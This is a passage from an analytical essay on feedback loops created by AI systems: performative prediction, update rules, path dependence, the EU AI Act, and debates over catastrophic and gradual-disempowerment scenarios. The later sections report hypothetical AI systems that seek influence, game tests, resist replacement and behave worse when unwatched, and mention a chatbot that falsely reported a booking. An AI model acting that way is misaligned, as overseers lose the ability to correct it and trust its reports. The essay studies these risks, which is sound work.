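The operator can still switch the action on and off and compare the results. This suits Google's traffic experiment, which alternated by day, because traffic usually settles within hours. The comparison understates effects that take longer to build up and fade. Suppose an action would eventually change some quantity by 1, and in each period the quantity moves half the remaining distance toward its new level. If the operator alternates between on and off, the quantity settles at ⅔ at the end of each "on" period and ⅓ at the end of each "off" period, so the measured difference is a third of the true effect. If the quantity moves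 a tenth of the distance each period, the measured difference is about 5% of the true effect.

Measuring the effect of aerosol injection reliably by switching it off would take decades, because the climate responds slowly, and the warming it was meant to prevent would return in that time. The operators would instead have to use a climate model to estimate what would have happened without the injections, and that model would probably be much like the one they had used to plan them. If both models wrongly showed no effect on the monsoon, the operators would fail to foresee a drought the aerosols caused and would then attribute it to natural variation.

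## Why these loops are hard to correct

An operator who has measured a loop's effects and found them harmful still has to choose a correction. The operator can update the system more gradually, train it to account for its own influence, limit what it can do, or switch it off. Each correction works on some loops and fails on others, and people have often adapted to the system before anyone tries to correct it.

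### Smaller and slower updates

In the second flu town, publishing last winter's result as this winter's forecast produced wild swings, because infections moved by more than the forecast did. The health department could instead move its forecast only part of the way toward the latest result:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \alpha\,\bigl(R(p_t)-p_t\bigr).$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is the original rule. In that town, $R(p)=0.9-1.25p$, so the forecast's distance from the fixed point of 40% changes by a factor of $1-2.25\alpha$ each winter.

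| Winter | Forecast, $\alpha=1$ | Forecast, $\alpha=0.5$ | Forecast, $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 15% | 38% | 56% |
| 3 | 71% | 40% | 52% |
| 4 | 1% | 40% | 49% |
| 5 | 89% | 40% | 47% |

Moving halfway fixes the problem almost at once. Developers can do something similar with a large model by taking one small training step on each new batch of data instead of fitting the batch completely. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that this method, repeated gradient descent, also converges to a stable model under certain conditions.

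The last column shows the drawback of too much caution. If a new strain of flu moved the fixed point from 40% to 50%, a department using $\alpha=0.1$ would still be almost five points too low after three winters. The best step size depends on how strongly people react, which the department may not know.

Smaller steps cannot stabilise an amplifying loop. In the bank run example, a small change in the forecast near 50% changes withdrawals by 1.5 times as much. Partial updates multiply the distance from 50% by $1+0.5\alpha$, which is above 1 for every positive $\alpha$, so the forecast still moves away from 50%. With $\alpha=0.1$ the distance takes about 14 rounds to double, compared with fewer than two when $\alpha=1$. The slower growth gives the bank's managers time to act.

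Gentler updates also leave the destination unchanged. If retraining would settle on a bad model, smaller steps reach the same model later.

### Training a system to allow for its own influence

A developer who wants the performative optimum has to learn how the data respond to different models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* proposes doing this in two stages. The method is simplest when the model shifts each record by an amount proportional to its parameters:

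$$z = z_0 + A\theta .$$

Here $z_0$ is what the record would have been without the model's influence, and $A$ is the strength of that influence. The developer first deploys a varied set of models to estimate $A$, then uses the estimate to calculate which model would have the lowest error after its own deployment.

The video platform predicts clicks, which are yes-or-no events, but the same steps work there:

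1. The platform randomly assigns 10,000 visitors to a prediction of 0.2 and another 10,000 to a prediction of 0.6, and positions the video accordingly. About 36% of the first group click and 48% of the second.
2. The click rate rose by 0.12 when the prediction rose by 0.4, a slope of 0.3. Extending the line back to a prediction of zero gives a click rate of 0.3.
3. The platform puts the estimated click rate, $0.3+0.3\theta$, into the formula for squared error and finds the minimum at 0.375, the true optimum.

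Retraining would have settled at 0.429, and the platform would never have tried either test value. Chance typically moves the answer by about 0.01 with 10,000 visitors in each group, but by about 0.1 with only 100. With the smaller groups, the platform would more likely than not end up with a worse prediction than retraining gives.

During the experiment, the platform has to use predictions it believes are wrong. This does little harm when the stakes are clicks, but a lender would have to charge some people the wrong interest rate. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) reduces the amount of exploration by using the developer's knowledge of the loss function. The developer can use data from one model to calculate how any other model would score if the data stayed the same, and a limit on how far the data can move bounds the error in that score. Suppose the platform currently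 predicts a click rate of 0.429 and knows that the actual rate moves by at most 0.3 times any change in the prediction. It can then rule out every prediction below 0.13 or above 0.73 without trying one. When the data respond by a linear shift, the method's total extra error over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, so the average per round shrinks toward zero.

*Zero-Regret Performative Prediction Under Inequality Constraints* (2023) estimates $A$ while the system is running and lets the developer impose limits on the solution. But all these methods require data on how people respond. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for cases where people take years to adapt and a developer can learn only from real deployments.

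A developer may also assume the wrong kind of response, such as a linear one when people's reactions actually level off, and more data won't correct that mistake. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a method by Xue and Sun that considers a range of possible responses and chooses the model that performs best in the worst case. This is safer, but it loses some accuracy if the original estimate was right.

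### Why the optimum can mean more steering

The slope of the video platform's performative risk has two parts. With $p$ for the click rate,

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{PR}}{d\theta} = 2(\theta-p) + 0.3\,(1-2\theta).$$

The first part measures how well the prediction fits the current clicks, and the second measures how the error changes because the clicks change. Retraining uses only the first part and stops when that part reaches zero. At a prediction of 0.429, the second part is still 0.043, so an algorithm that uses both parts lowers the prediction to make clicks more predictable. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the combined slope the performative gradient. A developer who includes the second part in the training method has given the algorithm an explicit incentive to steer clicks.

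The steering on this platform is slight. In the earlier version with stronger influence, the optimum moves the click rate from 50% to either 20% or 80%.

The optimum can also be harmful. Some American school districts predict which students will fail to graduate and give those students extra help. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of graduating without help and an 80% chance with it, and the model must predict yes or no. If it predicts that the student will graduate, the school gives no help and the prediction is wrong 40% of the time. If it predicts that the student won't graduate, the school helps and the prediction is wrong 80% of the time. The performatively optimal model therefore predicts that the student will graduate, and the student gets no help.

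The district can avoid this by changing the objective. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that once a developer has learned how each student's outcome depends on the prediction, they can reuse those estimates with a different loss function. The district could choose whichever prediction leads to more graduations. But the output would be a decision about who gets help, and a teacher who read it as a forecast would think a student with an 80% chance of graduating was going to fail.

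Fybish and Susnjak describe a related dispute over whether to counteract performativity as a nuisance or accept it as a possible benefit. The philosopher Khosrowi finds neither view satisfactory, because counteracting it may give up good effects and accepting it may let developers' values damage a model's credibility. Separating the forecast from the decision would help with credibility, because the district could publish the student's chances both with and without help and then say whether it had chosen to help.

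### Limits on reach, actions and shared models

An operator can weaken a loop by letting the system influence fewer people. If only half of the second flu town heard the forecast, and the rest behaved as if no outbreak were coming, the response would become $R(p)=0.9-0.625p$. Retraining would then converge, but at an infection rate of 55% instead of 40%, because fewer people would take precautions. Smaller updates would also stabilise the forecast, but would keep the infection rate at 40%.

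Limiting how many people receive a prediction helps with amplifying loops, where smaller updates fail. In the bank run example, suppose some depositors never hear the forecast and leave their money in the bank. If they make up more than a ninth of all depositors, the only forecast that comes true is zero withdrawals, so no forecast can sustain a run. The protection disappears if those depositors see a queue outside the bank and join it, so anyone limiting who gets the prediction has to count the people who learn of it from others.

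A limit on the size of each action prevents the worst outcomes but may leave the loop unstable. In the worked example at the start, a gain of 1.2 with a measurement one step old made the error grow without limit. If the controller can change the error by at most 0.5 per step, the error settles into an endless cycle of −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With this limit, the controller also can't keep up with any outside disturbance that adds more than 0.5 per step.

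Limits on individual actions can also fail when many systems act together. In Kohli's simulation, trading agents sold gradually, but their combined selling deepened market falls.

Using several models limits how many people a single fault can affect. It also makes evaluation easier, because people who use another model can serve as a comparison group if the two groups don't affect each other much. But each developer learns from less data, and separate models don't necessarily make the loop stable. Kohli found that adding providers made no difference when every agent kept the same rules for selling. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite work by Piliouras and Yu in which several developers train on data that all their models influence, and the models either converge or behave chaotically, depending on the conditions.

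### Why switching off may not undo the change

Switching off an AI system stops its future actions, but people and institutions may have reorganised around it. Suppose a town's bus company runs 12 buses a day if at least 500 people a day rode the previous year, and four otherwise. About 700 people a day ride when there are 12 buses, but only 300 when there are four. The company is running 12 buses when an AI-run taxi service arrives and takes 250 of their daily riders. That leaves 450, so the company cuts the service to four buses the next year. The town bans the taxis after two years, but the four buses attract only 300 riders a day, so the company keeps running four.

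| Year | Taxi service | Buses a day | Bus riders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 12 | 700 |
| 2 | Yes | 12 | 450 |
| 3 | Yes | 4 | 50 |
| 4 | No | 4 | 300 |
| 5 | No | 4 | 300 |

The taxis have gone, but 400 former riders don't come back because the buses they used no longer run. This is an example of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on what happened earlier as well as on present conditions. To restore the old service, the town would have to pay for 12 buses for a year. Ridership would then return to 700, and the company would keep the buses running without further help.

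If the town had banned the taxis after six months, the buses would still have averaged 575 riders a day that year, so the company would have kept its timetable and all 700 riders could have returned. A six-month trial would have made the service look easy to reverse. A smaller service that took only 150 riders would have left 550 on the buses, and the town could have removed it at any time without lasting effects.

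Much of the theory of performative prediction doesn't cover such cases. One common model of slow adaptation, which Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, assumes that a fixed share $\lambda$ of the old data pattern survives each period while the rest adjusts to the current model. If $\lambda$ is 0.9 per month, only 28% of a withdrawn model's influence remains after a year. Under assumptions like this, the influence eventually fades, but in the bus town it persists because the taxis moved the town from one of its two stable states to the other.

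In the X experiment, real users kept following the accounts they had added under the ranked feed after it was switched off, which is a mild form of path dependence. Switching a system off can also cause harm, as with termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow a sudden stop to solar geoengineering, or an exchange that stops closing losing positions during a crash.

### Human approval when decisions outpace people

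Requiring a person to approve each action works if the system acts slowly. A committee can review a yearly change in aerosol injections, although that delay weakens control. But if a trading system places 100 orders a second and each review takes a minute, 6,000 reviewers would be needed at once. Each would see only one order, so none would notice 100 reasonable orders adding up to a sell-off.

Waiting for approval also means the system acts on older measurements. The formula from the worked example shows that a controller that runs once a second with fresh measurements is stable up to a gain of 2, but that the limit falls to about 0.026 if every action waits a minute for approval. Adding the approval step without lowering the gain could therefore make a stable loop unstable, while lowering the gain enough to keep it stable makes the controller respond very slowly.

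People can instead decide in advance what a fast system may do. The operator of a navigation app, for instance, could limit how many drivers the app diverts to one street in five minutes. The operator could also set the app to suspend the diversions and return to routes based on typical traffic if speeds on that street fall below a certain level.

It is hard to decide beforehand when an automatic check should stop one of these systems. A check that runs every minute and raises a false alarm once in a thousand runs will stop the system more than once a day on average. If the operator makes the check less sensitive, it will react later to real trouble. The check should also use measurements that the system can't easily influence, such as roadside speed sensors rather than users' phones. If several firms choose the same stopping condition, their systems may all stop at once.

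A fallback may also go out of date. In the fourth year, if the town's commuters were told to take the bus again, they would find a service with four buses a day. Operators therefore need to test fallbacks regularly while the main system is still running, and keep the staff and equipment the fallbacks require.

### What European law requires

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has a rule about feedback loops in "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. The high-risk category includes credit scoring, emergency triage and some safety components of regulated products. Developers of these learning systems must prevent biased outputs from affecting the system's later inputs, or make this as unlikely as they can, and must take suitable measures against any such loops that remain.

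No company has to comply with this rule yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender could therefore release a model in November 2027 and might be able to keep retraining it without having to comply, because it isn't clear that retraining alone would count as a significant design change.

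The rule in Article 15 is also narrow. The legal scholar Finck (2025) notes that it names only systems that keep learning, though the Act's general requirement for consistent performance may also cover fixed models. The rule also allows some risk to remain. It doesn't specify whether a model counts as continuing to learn if its developer retrains it every few months and releases it as a new version. Because the rule concerns biased outputs, it may not cover a loop that only makes forecasts swing between extremes.

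Other articles of the AI Act cover several of the corrections discussed here. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers must check their data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it or stop it in a safe state. Developers must also keep automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could help researchers estimate a system's influence, but six months is too short to study borrowers who take years to adapt. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as one way to make a system robust.

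Ordinary video recommenders and trading programs are not on the high-risk list. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes and systems developed and used solely for scientific research, which should include the simulated climate controllers.

The Digital Services Act covers recommenders on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The first of these services had to comply from August 2023. Each company must assess at least once a year whether its service, including its recommender systems, creates systemic risks, for example to elections, public health or fundamental rights. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and offer users at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling them. The X experiment suggests that this option may do little for people whose ranked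 feed has already changed whom they follow.

Both laws require companies to look for harm, but neither requires the randomised holdouts or group trials that could show whether the system caused it. Neither sets a numerical limit on how many people may depend on one model or on how strongly a system may respond to its own data. The AI Act can require a developer to withdraw or disable a high-risk system that breaks the Act's rules. In the bus town, the taxi company would comply by taking its cars off the road, but nobody would have to bring back the other eight buses.

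## Whether such loops could cause a catastrophe

The lasting damage in the bus town was a thin timetable, which one year of extra spending could repair. A catastrophe would need vastly larger damage that nobody could repair afterwards. Researchers have described several ways in which AI might cause one, and those that involve feedback loops mostly share four steps:

1. AI systems gain wide reach, so that their decisions affect a large part of an economy, a government or a natural system.
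2. A loop amplifies a disturbance faster than people can respond, or where they can't see it.
3. The disturbance spreads because systems are coupled, meaning that a change in one changes the others.
4. The damage can't be undone.

All four steps have to happen. If each had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 6%. At 80% each, it would be 41%. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, but the arithmetic helps explain why people who disagree only moderately about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion.

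### Testing the steps

Amplification has the best support. In the stock market crash of May 2010, automated selling pushed prices down within minutes, too fast for people to step in. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect more such loops as companies deploy AI agents that adapt to one another. Under modest conditions, a single program using Q-learning settles on the best behaviour, but several programs learning at once can keep adjusting to one another in cycles and never settle. In some games the learning becomes chaotic, meaning that a tiny initial difference leads to completely different behaviour later, and chaos can become the norm as the number of agents grows. A small change in a setting, such as how often agents try something new, can also abruptly alter which outcomes are stable. A group of agents could therefore behave well through many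 small adjustments and then fail after one more.

Most of this evidence comes from small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms. As of early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI agents add the potential for very fast, very large loops outside high-frequency trading. One seller's small price cut might make a huge number of shopping agents switch at once, and all of them would then respond to the seller's reaction. That would be disruptive but far from catastrophic.

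A system can cover the whole planet without having much power over it. *A Government of Agents* (Halpern, 2026) describes platforms that aim to combine sensing, prediction and action on a very large scale. They include the European Union's Destination Earth, a digital model of the planet, and software from the American company Palantir that proposes courses of action to military analysts. Halpern considers it an open question whether Palantir's technology delivers what the company promises. Destination Earth observes and simulates the planet, but it can change the planet only through people who act on its results.

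Financial markets are clearly coupled, since the 2010 crash spread from futures to shares. The evidence that AI, the economy and politics are dangerously coupled is mostly historical and much less precise.

The evidence is weakest for permanent damage. Both market crashes ended within hours, and X users could have unfollowed the accounts they added under the ranked feed. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but poor evidence that the damage would last, because economies recovered. Still, the lack of a precedent isn't very reassuring, because one permanent failure would be enough for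 a catastrophe.

### Scenarios that need only ordinary systems

A misaligned agent is an AI system that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Some catastrophe scenarios depend on a misaligned agent that seeks power, but others require only many ordinary AI systems doing roughly what their owners want.

Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. The accumulative example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and internet-connected household devices have given criminals new ways to attack essential networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders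 a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The shock in this story is a deliberate attack, but feedback loops have already reduced society's ability to recover from it. For example, citizens resist surveillance, the government responds with more of it, and democratic institutions weaken. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build and validate models of these feedbacks. The story therefore describes a possible path but not how likely it is.

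*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence without any sudden shock. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because both depend on human work. Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, which gives people money to spend, and governments need cooperative taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that dependence fades. Companies and states that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. People might stay rich for a long time while losing influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy.

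Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on them. The comparison is useful because it draws on real governments. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that existing institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens.

An obvious reply is that governments would regulate companies that stopped serving the public. Kulveit and colleagues answer that influence can run the other way. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its wealth to shape both policy and public attitudes. A simple model shows how much depends on the direction. Let $x$ be how far companies' conduct has drifted from the public interest, and $y$ how much stricter regulation is than usual:

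$$x_{t+1} = 1.05\,x_t - 0.3\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 0.5\,y_t + c\,x_t .$$

If $c$ is 0.3, regulators respond to the drift by tightening the rules. If $c$ is −0.3, companies use their gains to weaken the rules. The table starts with a drift of 1 and normal regulation.

| Year | Drift if regulators respond | Drift if regulation never changes | Drift if companies weaken the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
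| 5 | 0.69 | 1.28 | 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 4.46 |

The numbers are invented, but the coupling is equally strong in the cases with the best and worst results. Showing that systems are fragile therefore requires evidence that their connections amplify harm, not just that the systems are closely connected.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that even a successful correction can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits to support citizens who have lost their jobs, those citizens regain an income but depend on a state that no longer needs them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk arising from many systems together. It concludes that much of the remedy would depend on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs, and less of it on the design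 of any single model.

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) begins by arguing that trial and error works well for goals that are quick and easy to measure, such as reducing the number of reported crimes, but badly for goals such as actually preventing crime. Machine learning makes measurable goals much easier to pursue, so the gap between the measure and the real aim widens. Police could improve their figures by suppressing complaints, and companies could raise profits by manipulating customers. The chatbot that learned to report a booking it hadn't made is a small example of this problem.

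People would correct the measures at first, but Christiano expects the task would eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so they would need help from AI systems that also pursue something measurable. People might never all agree that something has gone wrong, because they really would be getting richer for a while.

### Scenarios that need a misaligned agent

Christiano's post also describes AI systems that seek influence. Training favours systems that score well, and scoring well can help these systems gain influence. Tests for good behaviour could then select systems that are good at passing the tests rather than systems that behave well.

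Such systems would be useful and look harmless until a war, natural disaster or cyberattack left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. The failure of a few systems would change conditions, and other systems would then fail because they faced data unlike anything in their training, making distribution shift an amplifying loop. This could cause a severe breakdown even if every system were ordinary. Influence-seeking systems would make the breakdown much harder to reverse, because they would try to keep control afterwards.

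Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, doubted that a world only partly under human control would last. He argued that if people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to align other systems and to undo harms such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had lost the power to undo such harms, they would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that a takeover could follow the measurement problems quickly, perhaps within about a year, which would make the slow scenario mainly the early part of an abrupt one. Kulveit and colleagues disagree, since their account does not require any AI system to seize power.

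In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated to AI. If society relied on the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, it would have no other way to get the work done. Most of the AI systems also wouldn't want to be replaced, and they could stop anyone who tried to replace them. Of these two obstacles, only the resistance depends on the AI systems being misaligned.

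The 2019 post describes what failure might look like, but Christiano said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### A claim about planetary systems

Pérez-Ortiz argues that AI systems built for efficiency or narrow goals, without regard to their wider and long-term effects, are more likely to worsen instability than reduce it. The claim covers only "wicked" problems, such as climate policy, in which people disagree about the goal, every intervention changes the problem, and effects take a long time to appear.

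Pérez-Ortiz's paper presents no new data and relies on other studies, including those on self-driving cars and extra travel. In another example, drones reduce pesticide use on individual fields, but most small farms can't get the technology. The drones may therefore speed up the shift toward large single-crop farms, which depend heavily on pesticides. AI-planned patrols against poachers can improve detection but make local communities lose trust in rangers. These examples show that a system can meet its target and still do harm, but they don't show that harm is more common than benefit, because Pérez-Ortiz selected them to illustrate failure.

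Pérez-Ortiz says that the claim would be false if planet-centred systems, which are designed with these wider effects in mind, didn't reduce rebound effects or keep natural and social systems within safer limits. This tests whether the proposed design helps, but not whether ordinary AI does more harm than good. Ordinary systems might reduce instability on balance even if planet-centred ones reduce it further. For a better test, researchers would choose a set of deployments and decide which problems count as wicked beforehand, then compare the wider effects with what happens without AI. If they classified the problems afterwards, they could dismiss any success by saying that the problem was simple and the claim didn't cover it.

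Pharand-Deschênes's *Earth Is the Training Distribution* argues that AI speeds up economic growth, which pushes ice sheets and forests closer to collapse, and that the resulting emergencies create pressure to deploy more AI without safeguards. The essay doesn't measure how strongly emergencies have that effect. It cites an estimate that AI servers in the United States could emit 24 to 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2030. That is only about a tenth of a percent of the world's energy-related emissions, so the argument depends on AI's indirect effects.

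### Reasons to expect damping

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. consider only feedback that increases risk, when people also notice what is happening to them and resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws, labour protections and political systems, so AI will probably spread at different speeds, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

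The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance but argue that AI surveillance and automated security forces could defeat it. In Kasirzadeh's example, resistance to surveillance leads to more surveillance. The historical evidence for the criticism is also mixed, since Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Jedlička also expects that the anticipation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives. Resistance therefore makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less plausible, but it doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

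The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect people to adapt to AI much as they have to earlier technologies. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan expects this to take decades and describes preparation for catastrophic risks as unfinished but on track. The two want governments to concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. They argue that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

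The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. The group expects a profound jump in AI capabilities within two to ten years. Both sides agree that such a jump would matter. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through AI that repeatedly improves itself.

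Slow adoption is a good reason to worry less about fast loops because it gives people time to find faults and set limits. It is a weaker reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment, which does not require a jump in capabilities. Decades of slow adoption would also give companies, schools and governments time to reorganise around AI, which would make AI harder to withdraw.

Many systems have too little effect on the world to start a dangerous loop. A hurricane forecast doesn't move the storm, and competition can leave a company with little influence over its users. Researchers who measured the effects of ordinary systems have often found them to be small, as in the experiments with Google's routes and Facebook's feeds, although such experiments can miss slow effects.

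AI can also make natural and social systems more stable by providing better measurements sooner, which shortens the delay before a correction. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 8,500 publications and found great potential for AI in research on oceans, fresh water, cities and interconnected shocks. One use is detecting tipping points in the Earth system, where a small further change would cause a large and possibly irreversible shift. Most of the benefits are still only potential, and the report also says that researchers still dispute whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall. Google DeepMind helped fund the work and employs two of the contributors.

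### Where the two sides part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and observations could help to answer each of them.

| Question | Evidence for greater risk | Evidence for lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly do organisations hand decisions to AI? | Banks, power companies and armies drop human approval within a few years | Adoption takes decades, and operators keep limits they have tested |
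| Do institutions correct harmful changes? | Rules weaken as AI companies gain wealth | Rules tighten after failures and the failures become rarer |
| Can people withdraw a system they rely on? | Governments keep a harmful system because they have no replacement | Operators switch systems off in regular drills and services continue |
| Do AI systems seek influence for themselves? | Systems behave worse when they think nobody is watching | Good behaviour continues in tests that systems can't recognise |

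Strong economic growth wouldn't count against gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues expect growth to continue while people lose influence. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would support the economic part of their account, but it wouldn't show that voters were losing influence too. Researchers would also have to check whether governments became less responsive to voters as they depended less on taxes from workers.

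A long run of small, quickly corrected failures is also ambiguous. It could mean that institutions are learning, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Christiano warns that if people fix every small failure promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that persuades them to address the larger danger. Recovery from a failure that affected several systems at once would be a better sign.

The two sides could still agree on many precautions. Hammond and colleagues suggest pausing interactions between AI systems when their behaviour crosses set limits, controlling when models update, and capping the number of agents that interact. Kasirzadeh wants regulators in different sectors to share data on how harms are building up. These measures fit with Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on resilience. The two sides disagree more about the most advanced models, for which Kasirzadeh recommends central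 controls similar to those on nuclear weapons. Those controls are justified only if a sudden loss of control is reasonably likely, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.
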